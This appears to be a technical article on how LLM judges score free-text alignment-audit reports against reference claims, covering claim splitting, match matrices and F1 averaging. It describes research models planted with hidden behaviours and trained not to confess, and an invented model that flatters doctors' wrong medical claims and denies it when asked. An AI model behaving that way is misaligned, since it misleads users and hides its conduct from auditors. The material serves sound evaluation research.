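# Claim granularity and claim matching in LLM-judged open-ended alignment evaluations

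## How a free-text answer is scored against reference claims

Alignment evaluations test whether an AI model behaves as its developers intend. Many use fixed questions with fixed answers, but others ask for prose, such as a report on what is wrong with another model, an explanation of a decision, or a list of flaws in a piece of work. To score the prose, evaluators split it into separate claims and have a language model decide which of them match a list of reference claims, which the evaluators already hold to be correct. They usually report precision (the share of the answer's claims that match the list), recall (the share of the list that the answer covers), and F1, which combines the two.

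The same texts can get very different scores depending on how finely they are split into statements and how many matches each statement is allowed.

### Why some evaluations need free text and a judge

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an alignment audit as a systematic search of a model for tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a hidden goal. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's problems, so nobody can tell how many an auditor missed. Researchers therefore use extra training to plant known behaviours in test models, then measure how many an auditor, human or AI, finds. One of Anthropic's auditing agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though the company warns that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise in real models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such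 models around 14 behaviours and trained them not to confess when asked.

A model may write insecure code only when it sees one rare string of characters, or give harmful advice only on one topic. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, argue that there are too many possible triggers for any fixed test suite to uncover such behaviours reliably. Somebody therefore has to work out what the behaviour is and describe it in plain language, even though a written report is harder to mark than a fixed set of tests.

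Multiple choice would not work either, because an auditor who reads "(b) it promotes a brand" among the options knows what to look for. Even in ordinary benchmarks, the options alone can help identify the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% accuracy on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options, where guessing gives 10%.

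Free text closes that leak but is harder to mark. A behaviour can be described correctly in any number of ways, so a program that looks for identical strings will reject most correct answers. Instead, a language model judge receives the answer and the reference and decides whether they match. Chandak and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can establish whether an answer is correct. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. A judge with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The far larger DeepSeek v3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it, while multiple-choice marking reached 0.26.

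These are good figures, but they come from comparing one short answer with one reference. An audit report and the list of reference claims each contain several statements, so even if the judge gets every comparison right, the score still depends on how the evaluator counts.

### An example audit

Suppose researchers have trained a model to behave badly in two ways, and have written down four reference claims, the statements that the evaluation treats as correct:

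- r1: "the model agrees with users' wrong medical claims"
- r2: "it does so when the user claims to be a doctor"
- r3: "it denies this when asked"
- r4: "it promotes one brand"

An auditor questions the model for a while and hands in a report with four answer claims, the statements under evaluation:

- p1: "the model goes along with false statements about medicine"
- p2: "it agrees when a user gives a wrong dosage"
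- p3: "it does this for users who say they are doctors, and denies it if questioned"
- p4: "it slips errors into the code it writes"

The example is invented but plausible, since the behaviours in Sheshadri and colleagues' suite include deferring to users who are wrong and a subtle bias towards self-promotion. On a common-sense reading, this auditor did fairly well. The report describes the medical behaviour, the condition that triggers it and the cover-up. It misses the brand promotion, p2 mostly repeats p1 with one added detail, and p4 is a false accusation.

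### From two texts to a match matrix

The evaluator first splits both texts into claims, usually aiming for atomic claims, which the chosen splitting rule does not divide further. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), an open-source version of the widely used factual-accuracy measure FActScore, defines an atomic fact as a short statement containing a single piece of information. A language model usually does the splitting. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instructs the model to write short, self-contained statements and, where possible, to break up compound claims, which join several statements that could be true or false separately. A model following that instruction would split the auditor's p3, a compound claim, into two, giving the report five answer claims.

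Some evaluations have no separate step that splits an answer into claims. Sheshadri and colleagues have their auditing agent write one file for each behaviour it suspects, so the agent under test decides how to divide its own answer. Someone must also decide how finely to divide the reference list. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in other people's benchmarks. It used 17 tasks that experts had revised as its reference, and divided the revisions into 24 separate issues. This division left the experts' corrections unchanged but set the number of issues an auditing model had to find.

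Counting claims also relies on assumptions. Lage and Ostermann list those behind FActScore, including that every atomic fact matters equally and that pieces of information in the reference source do not overlap. The audit example fits neither assumption well. Brand promotion makes up half of the model's misconduct but only a quarter of the list, and r2 cannot be understood without r1.

Next comes judging. The judge takes one answer claim and one reference claim at a time and decides whether they match. Four claims on each side make sixteen decisions, which together form the match matrix:

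| | r1 (agrees with wrong medical claims) | r2 (when the user claims to be a doctor) | r3 (denies it when asked) | r4 (promotes one brand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 (goes along with false medical statements) | match | – | – | – |
| p2 (agrees with wrong dosages) | match | – | – | – |
| p3 (does so for doctors, and denies it) | – | match | match | – |
| p4 (slips errors into code) | – | – | – | – |

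The judge accepts four pairs: p1–r1, p2–r1, p3–r2 and p3–r3. Claim p1 simply paraphrases r1. Matching p2 to r1 is more debatable, because agreeing with a wrong dosage is only one instance of agreeing with wrong medical claims, and a stricter judge might reject the pair. The row for p4 is empty because the claim is false, and the column for r4 is empty because the auditor never noticed the brand promotion.

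Each cell of a match matrix can hold a graded label instead of a yes or no. Tu and colleagues, for example, have their judge label each pair as aligned, partial or unrelated. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for checking answers about scientific papers, matches claims without a judge. It converts each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, computes the similarity of every pair, and counts pairs above 0.9 as matches. Other evaluations skip the matrix. Sheshadri and colleagues show the judge the planted behaviour and all of the auditor's predictions, up to ten, and ask for a single verdict of found or not found. This is reasonable when each model has exactly one planted behaviour, but with four reference claims, a single verdict would not show which ones the auditor had found.

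The third step is the pairing rule, which limits how many partners each claim may have when the score is computed. It matters when a claim has more than one match. In the example, two answer claims match r1, and p3 matches both r2 and r3. *PaperTrail* sets no limit. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, allows every item at most one partner. It also reverses the order of the steps. An algorithm first pairs the items by the words they share, and the judge then checks only those pairs. For the audit, this would mean at most four decisions instead of sixteen. However, the algorithm can give a correct claim in unusual words the wrong partner, and the judge then never compares it with the right one.

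### Precision, recall and F1

The last step is to aggregate. An answer claim is matched if it has at least one partner left after the pairing rule, and a reference claim is covered on the same condition. Then:

precision = matched answer claims / all answer claims

recall = covered reference claims / all reference claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. In a worked example from *ListQA*, a model gives two correct items from a reference list of four. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.67, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.75. A report therefore can't get a high F1 just by making a few safe claims, or by listing every fault a model could conceivably have.

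Textbook formulas use one count of correct items, the true positives, as the numerator of both precision and recall. Claim matching breaks this habit, because one answer claim may cover two reference claims and two answer claims may share one. Write *a* for the matched answer claims out of *n*, and *b* for the covered reference claims out of *m*. Then

F1 = 2*ab* / (*am* + *bn*)

This simplifies to the familiar 2*a* / (*n* + *m*) only when *a* and *b* are equal, which is always true if every claim has at most one match. Each unmatched claim, on either side, then increases the denominator and lowers the score.

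Scoring needs a convention for empty lists of claims. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) set precision, recall and F1 to 0 whenever a denominator is zero. This is harmless for most classification tasks but awkward for audits, which often include a control model with nothing planted in it. Kutsyk and Zieliński, for example, include one among their eight models. An auditor who correctly reports nothing for the control would get an F1 of 0. Controls are better scored with a separate measure, such as the rate of false reports.

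Some evaluations report only precision or only recall. FActScore measures precision and not recall, as Lage and Ostermann point out, so a biography with three safe sentences can score higher than a full one. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report only recall in *Introspection Adapters*, where they train an add-on that makes a model describe its own planted behaviours. For a model with 52 planted behaviours, the answers to 100 general questions revealed 16, a recall of 0.31. This figure doesn't count behaviours the model reported but didn't have, although Shenoy and colleagues list a high rate of false reports among the method's limitations. Precision can also mislead, because a claim missing from the reference list may still be true, so Tu and colleagues decline to call their own figure precision.

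The example audit's score depends on the matching rules as well as the match matrix. Whether p2 counts as matched depends on whether r1 may have two partners, and whether r3 counts as covered depends on whether p3 may have two. Splitting the claims differently also changes the matrix. Even if the report's four claims stay the same, its F1 can range from 0 to 0.75. It is 0 if the evaluator leaves the reference list as one long claim and the judge requires an answer claim to match all of it. It is 0.75 if the reference list is split into four claims and every accepted pair counts. Splitting p3 in two would raise the upper figure to 0.77.

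### Averaging over many reports

An evaluation usually covers more than one report, and the evaluator can average scores across them in two ways. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each report and takes the mean. Micro-averaging adds up the claims and matches from all the reports and computes a single F1 from the totals. According to *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011), macro-averaging gives every item equal weight, while micro-averaging gives more weight to items with more positive instances.

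Averaging F1 over reports can give a different score from pooling their claims. Suppose that in one audit the model has a single planted behaviour and the auditor names it in a single claim, for an F1 of 1. In a second audit, the model has ten planted behaviours and the auditor makes ten claims, two of which each match a different behaviour, for an F1 of 0.2. The mean F1 is 0.6. Pooling the audits gives 3 matches among 11 auditor claims and 11 planted behaviours, for an F1 of 0.27. The pooled score can also be higher than the mean. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that gets 80 of 100 cases right but finds only half of the cases in one class. Its pooled F1 is 80.0%, and its mean F1 over the classes is 75.7%.

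"Macro F1" has two meanings. Some researchers average the F1 scores, while others average precision and recall separately and compute F1 from the two averages. Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of the averages is always at least as high as the average F1 and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. Audits could come close to that extreme. Suppose one auditor makes a single correct claim about a model with 50 planted behaviours, and another makes 50 claims, only one of them correct, about a model with one planted behaviour. Precision and recall are 1 and 0.02 in the first audit and 0.02 and 1 in the second, so the F1 is about 0.04 in each audit and on average. But average precision and average recall are both 0.51, so the second formula gives two nearly useless reports a middling F1 of 0.51. The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a change to a classifier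 raises the F1 of the averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the average F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend averaging the F1 scores and, at the very least, stating which formula a paper uses.

Another reason to average scores over reports in audits, rather than pool counts, is that pooling weights each audited model by its number of reference claims, which depends partly on how the evaluator divides the list. Splitting one model's list into twice as many claims doubles that model's weight in pooled recall relative to the others, even though nobody has planted anything new in it.

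## What counts as one claim

Precision and recall both divide by a number of claims, so an evaluator must decide what counts as one claim before computing either. The usual practice of splitting text into small factual statements owes much to *FActScore* (2023), in which Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a language model's attempt, which gave 26 to 41 facts per biography on average. Other annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia.

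Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. Marking such a sentence as simply right or wrong either overlooks errors or discards true statements. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two texts. Wikipedia supports two thirds of the facts in one and a tenth in the other, but both score 0 if every fact has to be right.

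Their score assumes that all facts are equally important, that the source has no conflicts or overlaps, and that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come fairly close to meeting all three conditions. Audit reports often don't. For example, it is debatable whether p2 matches r1.

### Atomic and compound claims

*Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) defines an atomic claim as the smallest unit of information that someone could independently verify as true or false. A claim is too big, or compound, if it can be replaced by shorter claims that, taken together, are equivalent to it, and each of the shorter claims could be false while the others are true. For example, "The model promotes one brand and slips errors into code" is compound, but "The model promotes one brand" is not.

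*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) turns similar conditions into automatic measures of how well a model has split a claim. Correctness is the share of the pieces that the original claim supports, completeness is the probability that the pieces together cover the original, and "semantic entropy" rises with the number of distinct meanings among the pieces. A splitter that returns the original unchanged scores well on correctness and completeness but zero on semantic entropy.

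The test works well for statements joined by "and". Other kinds of sentence are harder.

The conditional "if the user claims to be a doctor, the model agrees with wrong dosages" implies neither of its two clauses. The user may not claim to be a doctor, and the model may not agree with anyone else. Splitting the sentence at the comma would therefore produce two claims that the auditor never made. The reference list in the audit example instead states the behaviour in r1 and the trigger in r2. That works if r1 means that the model sometimes agrees with wrong medical claims. If r1 means that the model does so with everyone, it is false of a model that defers only to doctors.

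Causal claims have the opposite problem, because they do imply their parts. "The model agrees with wrong dosages because its training rewarded agreement" implies that the model agrees, that training rewarded agreement, and that the reward produced the behaviour. An auditor can be right about the first two and wrong about the third. A splitter that drops "because" keeps the first two and loses the third, which is the hardest to get right. The splitting prompt in *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) guards against this with an instruction to preserve causal claims, along with dates, names, places and numbers. However, the three claims aren't independent, because the third can't be true if either of the others is false.

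The number of claims in a negated sentence depends on its logical structure. "The model does not give wrong dosages to nurses or pharmacists" makes two claims, because either denial could be false while the other is true. "The model does not give a wrong dosage and a false source in the same answer" makes one claim, because it rules out only the two errors occurring together.

Splitting a comparison also usually changes its meaning. "The model agrees with doctors more often than with patients" is true whether the rates are 90% and 80% or 10% and 5%. Splitting it into "often agrees with doctors" and "rarely agrees with patients" adds information that the auditor didn't give.

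Qualifiers such as "when asked" or "in 2026" are neither true nor false on their own, but some qualifiers add a second claim to the sentence they modify. The word "only" makes "The model agrees only with doctors" a compound claim, because the sentence means that the model agrees with doctors and that it doesn't agree with anyone else.

### Atomic under which rule?

Even simple sentences have no natural point at which to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This splits into one claim per state, but one could then extract "California has implemented a ban", and then "California exists". Each step produces a true statement with less information, and the last ones contain almost none.

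A splitting rule defines where splitting should stop. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, base theirs on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism. Each claim gives one property of one thing or event, or one relation between two, and they exclude claims that something exists. The claims don't have to be independent of each other, as long as the original sentence asserts each one. To build a splitter, they gave a language model 21 example splits that followed this rule. They then ran it and several other splitters on the same 6,000 biographies, which 12 models had written about 500 people. The coarsest splitter found 20.2 claims per biography and theirs found 43.5. Even theirs could have split further, since no splitter divided the date of Alfred Hitchcock's death into day, month and year.

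People and models also sometimes split the same sentence into different numbers of claims. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compares how human annotators and ChatGPT split 277 sentences. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences, with ChatGPT producing more for 48 and fewer for 18.

An evaluator could choose the level of detail that suits the judge. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure granularity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim. A level 0 claim contains a single fact, such as that *The String* is a collection of poetry, and a level 4 claim contains 16. Level −1 covers near-empty fragments such as "String exists". They also measured how confidently several small language models judged claims at each level. With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident at level 0, while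 a 3-billion-parameter T5 model was most confident at level 2, or four facts per claim. Confidence is only a proxy for accuracy, although the two correlated at 0.88 in their data. Still, if the best granularity depends on the judge, an evaluator who tunes the splitter to the judge will change the unit of counting whenever the judge changes.

Because "atomic" is relative to a splitting rule, two evaluations can both report scores over atomic claims and have counted different things.

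### What splitting does to recall

Suppose a reference list contains compound claims with *k* parts each, and an answer states each part with probability *q*, independently of the others. If the evaluator splits the reference claims into their parts, expected recall is simply the average chance of stating a part:

atomic recall = *q*

If the reference claims stay whole, the result depends on what the judge requires. A strict judge accepts a compound claim only if the answer states all *k* parts. Since the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply:

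strict recall = *q*^*k*

A lenient judge accepts the claim if the answer states any part at all. That fails only if the answer misses every part, which has probability (1 − *q*)^*k*:

lenient recall = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

For an auditor who states each part with probability 0.6, the results are:

| Parts per reference claim | Atomic recall | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
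| 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.936 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.078 | 0.990 |

When claims have three parts, an auditor with *q* = 0.6 has a recall of 0.216 under a strict judge and 0.936 under a lenient one. The judge's standard also affects how well recall separates auditors. Raising *q* to 0.8 more than doubles strict recall, to 0.512, but raises lenient recall only to 0.992. Recall is also not comparable between reference lists whose claims have different numbers of parts. Under a strict judge, an auditor with *q* = 0.6 scores 0.13 on four-part claims, while a worse one with *q* = 0.5 scores 0.25 on two-part claims.

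*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a fact-checking setup that accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part. This rule has to be built in, because a model judging an unsplit claim may not apply it. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. A judge whose prompt doesn't mention compound claims may vary in strictness from one claim to the next.

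### When the parts go together

Independence is a poor assumption for audits. An auditor who never notices the medical behaviour can't report what triggers it. To see the effect, suppose that with probability *ρ* the parts stand or fall together, so that the answer states all of them (with probability *q*) or none. Otherwise it states each part independently. Any two parts then have correlation *ρ*, and

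strict recall = *ρq* + (1 − *ρ*)*q*^*k*

lenient recall = *ρq* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*)

With *q* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.5 raises strict recall from 0.216 to 0.408 and lowers lenient recall from 0.936 to 0.768. With perfect correlation, both equal 0.6. Atomic recall is 0.6 throughout because it averages each part's chance of appearing, regardless of whether the parts appear together.

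Min and colleagues' results suggest that correlations of this size are realistic, although the results concern whether facts are true, not whether an answer mentions them. Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. If each fact had been right or wrong independently, about 85% of four-fact sentences would have contained both right and wrong facts. The observed share was 40%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 in this simple model.

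When space is limited, including one part can also leave less room for the others. If an auditor mentions two of the three parts in 80% of reports and only one in the rest, atomic recall is still 0.6, but the strict judge gives 0 and the lenient judge gives 1.

Splitting a claim into correlated parts also adds less evidence than it appears to. Three parts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide as much information about *q* as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent parts. Treating them as three independent trials makes the error bars on recall too narrow.

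### Splitting changes the weights

If the evaluator splits a finding into three claims, that finding counts three times as much as one kept as a single claim. In the audit example, the medical behaviour accounts for 75% of recall when the list has four claims, but 50% if the evaluator merges r1 to r3 into one.

Merging claims can reverse the ranking of two auditors. Suppose one auditor describes the medical behaviour completely but misses the brand promotion, while another reports only r1 and r4. On the list of four, the first auditor has a recall of 0.75 and the second 0.50. On the merged list with a lenient judge, the first has 0.50 and the second 1.00. Whether it is better to describe one problem fully or to notice both depends on the purpose of the audit, but here the way the claims were split decides it unintentionally.

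### The audit example, merged and unsplit

The original example has an F1 of 0.75 when every match counts, and 0.50 when each claim can be matched only once. Merging r1, r2 and r3 would give a single reference claim: "the model agrees with users' wrong medical claims, does so when the user claims to be a doctor, and denies it when asked". The report and its four claims would stay the same.

A lenient judge matches p1, p2 and p3 to the merged claim. If all three matches count, precision is 3/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.60. If each claim may have only one partner, only one of these matches counts. Precision then falls to 1/4 and F1 to 0.33, although the auditor has made no new mistake. Because of such mismatches in granularity, *CREDENCE* (2026) rejects one-to-one pairing for split claims and matches each claim to its closest counterpart.

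A strict judge who reads one answer claim at a time accepts none of them, so F1 is 0. This score depends on the word "this" in claim p3, which is that the model "does this" for users who say they are doctors, and denies it if questioned. If the splitter had replaced "does this" with "goes along with false statements about medicine", p3 would have covered the whole merged claim, and F1 would have been 0.33.

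The next version uses the four reference claims again and leaves the auditor's report as one long answer claim. The report states r1, r2 and r3, so a judge who looks for each reference claim in it accepts three pairs. The table compares the results with those of the earlier versions.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1, any number of partners | F1, one partner each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four answer claims, four reference claims | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
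| r1–r3 merged, lenient judge | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| r1–r3 merged, strict judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report left unsplit | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

(Precision and recall are for any number of partners.)

The unsplit report gets the highest score in the table, but its perfect precision is misleading. The report still contains the false accusation that the model slips errors into code, which no longer has its own row in the match matrix. The auditor could add ten more false accusations and keep the F1 of 0.86. If the judge instead rejected any answer claim containing an error, precision would be 0, which is no more informative. Precision over a single claim can only be 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish a report with one mistake from a report full of them. This is the strongest reason to split answers finely, and it is why Min and colleagues stopped using sentences as the unit.

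### How much real scores move

When Wanner and colleagues changed only the splitter, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, averaged over the 12 models, ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest figure came from a splitter that cut sentences along their grammatical structure and had a language model tidy the pieces. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentences. The other splitters gave between 33.0% and 35.3%. The coarsest and the finest both gave 33.0%, although the finest produced more than twice as many claims.

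Despite this agreement, individual models' scores changed with the choice of splitter. Going from the coarsest splitter to the finest raised Alpaca 13B's score from 35.1% to 38.9% and lowered GPT-4's from 54.8% to 51.1%, shrinking the gap between them from 19.7 points to 12.2. InstructGPT was narrowly ahead of Alpaca 65B with the coarsest splitter, at 43.2% to 42.8%, but behind it with the finest, at 40.1% to 44.0%.

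Other results suggest that model rankings usually stay the same when the scoring pipeline changes. When Lage and Ostermann replaced both the splitter and the verifier in FActScore, GPT-4's score dropped from 73.1% to 50.1%. But all ten models they tested kept the order they had under the original setup with ChatGPT as verifier, and the old and new scores correlated above 0.99. Because they changed both components at once, their result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the splitting. Still, scores from different pipelines clearly should not appear in the same ranking.

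A splitter's occasional mistakes matter less than the choice of splitting rule. *VetScore* (2026) manually checked 120 segments split from answers about veterinary medicine and found problems, mostly minor, in 11. Correcting them by hand changed the scores of those 11 segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

All these experiments checked answers against a large body of text. In that setting, splitting an answer more finely increases the number of both supported and unsupported facts, so the ratio can stay fairly steady. A short list of reference claims doesn't keep the ratio steady in this way, as the audit example shows.

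### Fragments that lose their context

Metropolitansky and Larson's criteria for good claim extraction are that the source text implies each claim, the claims cover everything verifiable in the text, and each claim keeps the context it needs. They leave out atomicity because splitting has no clear end point and because earlier studies found no consistent benefit for fact-checking. One of those studies, *MiniCheck*, reports that splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance, at two to four times the cost.

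Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove context that a fact-checker needs. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations, and a splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". The extracted claim gives no sign that context is missing, so a fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes regulating AI might mark it false, even though the original sentence was true.

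In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) measured losses of this kind. They had three small language models check claims from four datasets, first directly and then after breaking each claim into fixed slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. Accuracy fell with the slots in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop was from 88.7% to 61.1%, for Gemma 2 9B on FEVER, a set of short claims about facts in Wikipedia. The evidence could give some support to each slot without the whole claim being true, for example because it described two different events. When the models checked the extracted evidence against the full claim again, they recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy.

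The drop is evidence against rigid slots more than against splitting. When Dey and Collomosse let the number of pieces vary with the claim, Gemma scored 93.3% on FEVER, higher than without splitting. Qwen3 4B scored 87.2%, compared with 88.2% without splitting and 64.6% with slots. But on a dataset of longer claims, Qwen scored 5.3 points lower with flexible splitting than without splitting. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved accuracy only when each piece came with evidence chosen for that piece. Repeating the whole claim's evidence with every piece gave no reliable gain and sometimes made results worse.

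In audits, a fragment such as "it denies this" is risky because, on its own, it could match a reference claim about denying almost anything. The judge needs to be told what "this" refers to, even if the evaluator wants to score the denial separately.

### Separate marks for qualifiers

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) verifies each fact as a whole but scores its parts separately. It represents a fact as a base statement with optional qualifiers, such as time, place, cause or restrictions. In the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, the base is the population figure, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. The verifier sees the complete fact and marks any component that is wrong. The base and each qualifier count as separate units, and repeated units count only once. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores 2/3, whereas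 an all-or-nothing judge would give it 0.

They tested this on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from Min and colleagues' study, comparing the scores with those based on human annotation. With their main model, the average error was 0.082 when they scored the units separately and 0.092 when they scored each fact as a whole. Separate scoring also had a lower error with each of the other four models. Biographies suit the method well because they are full of dates and places, but audit findings may be harder to divide into units.

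Marking each part separately can give credit to a claim whose main point is false. If the population figure is wrong and the verifier marks only that as wrong, the correct year and exclusion still earn 2/3. In the audit example, an auditor could likewise earn credit for "when the user claims to be a doctor" even if the model doesn't have the behaviour it qualifies. An evaluator can prevent this by giving qualifiers credit only when the base is correct, a rule that Liu and colleagues don't use.

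On short claims with the evidence supplied, splitting still did worse than checking the claim whole. With Liu and colleagues' main model, splitting had a slightly lower F1, 85.9% against 86.2%. With a smaller version of that model, the scores were 83.5% and 87.6%. Their method rejected too many true claims because it rejected a claim if any part was rejected. The verifier's mistakes therefore produce the same *q*^*k* effect. If a verifier accepts each part of a true claim with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, it accepts a true three-part claim only 86% of the time.

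### A reference list coarser than the answer

Splitting claims finely can lower precision when the reference list is coarser. *PaperTrail* tested its claim extractor on 50 samples from each of two datasets. In one, human annotators had marked whole sentences in biomedical abstracts as claims, and the extractor's recall was 0.88 but its precision was only 0.63. In the other, a language model had produced the reference claims, and recall was 0.62 and precision 0.69.

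The extractor may have found several claims where the annotators marked one, which would explain the biomedical result. Suppose a reference sentence makes three statements and the extractor returns them separately. If only one is similar enough to the sentence to count as a match, recall is 1 because the sentence is covered, but precision is 1/3 because the other two count as errors, even though all three are true. *PaperTrail* predicts that precision will be underestimated for this reason, and reports that most of the unmatched claims were valid on inspection. It doesn't split the reference sentences and score again, so the size of the effect is unknown.

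A coarse reference list can lower precision, depending on how the judge matches claims. In the audit example, merging r1 through r3 left precision at 0.75 when a lenient judge could match several answer claims to the merged claim. Precision fell to 0.25 when only one of those matches could count, and to 0 when the judge required a single statement to contain the whole merged claim.

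## Splitting the answer, the reference or both

A full match matrix requires splitting both texts into claims. Many judges split only one text and read the other whole, which in the audit example takes four decisions instead of sixteen. Which text is split determines which mistakes the judge can find.

Suppose the judge splits the auditor's report into claims and looks for each one in the reference list. It rejects p4, the accusation that the model slips errors into code, because nothing on the list supports it. But it never checks for r4, the brand promotion, because the report doesn't mention it. If the judge instead splits the reference list and looks for each claim in the report, it finds that r4 is missing but overlooks p4, because no reference claim is about code. Splitting the answer therefore measures precision, and splitting the reference measures recall.

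Language models have been bad at spotting omissions, so asking a judge what an answer leaves out, without using the list, may not work well. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers missing, and asked which ones were gone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%. When lines were inserted into poems instead, all three models tested found them with an F1 close to 99.5%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a gap gives a model's attention mechanism nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 36% on average.

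Judges have the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges that compare a doctor's notes with a transcript of the consultation. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They then measured accuracy as how often a judge scored the damaged note below the intact one, with 0.5 being chance. Eight judge designs had accuracies of 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A pipeline that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note reached 0.79 on omissions. Asking separate questions about general criteria, without listing facts, reached only 0.57.

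Even with a list, the judges missed most omissions when they had no intact note for comparison. Fox and colleagues tested two methods, and the more sensitive one flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the intact ones. But their judges had to compile the list themselves, whereas an audit evaluator already has one.

### Four judge designs compared

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much the choice of text matters. In a single call, a judge read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. The four designs differed in their instructions:

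- **Answer split:** list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference.
- **Holistic:** assess correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.
- **Reference split:** list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each.
- **Both split:** do both, then give one label.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets: TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions; ASQA, whose reference answers cover several readings of an ambiguous question; and QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers. Each question had two candidate answers, giving 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference, labeled "supported". For TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, usually a popular misconception, labeled "unsupported". For ASQA, it was the first half of ASQA's list of sub-questions and short answers, and for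 QAMPARI, it was the first half of the answer list, both labeled "partially supported".

The table gives each judge's accuracy and, for Opus-4.6, the average number of tokens (input and output) per call. Sonnet-4.6 ran only two of the designs.

| Dataset | Design | Opus-4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet-4.6 | Tokens (Opus-4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Answer split | 0.7775 | 0.5650 | 0.5500 | 0.7150 | 570 |
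| | Holistic | 0.8500 | 0.7200 | 0.6975 | 0.8100 | 493 |
| | Reference split | 0.9750 | 0.9325 | 0.8675 | – | 631 |
| | Both split | 0.9000 | 0.8025 | 0.7550 | – | 852 |
| QAMPARI | Answer split | 0.9750 | 0.9275 | 0.9525 | 0.9625 | 803 |
| | Holistic | 0.9925 | 0.9975 | 0.9925 | 0.9950 | 511 |
| | Reference split | 0.9950 | 0.9950 | 0.9975 | – | 862 |
| | Both split | 0.9825 | 0.9875 | 0.9925 | – | 1,258 |
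| TruthfulQA | Answer split | 0.9750 | 0.9775 | 0.9625 | 0.9750 | 336 |
| | Holistic | 0.9700 | 0.9675 | 0.9300 | 0.9450 | 365 |
| | Reference split | 0.9850 | 0.9725 | 0.9550 | – | 327 |
| | Both split | 0.9800 | 0.9800 | 0.9675 | – | 431 |

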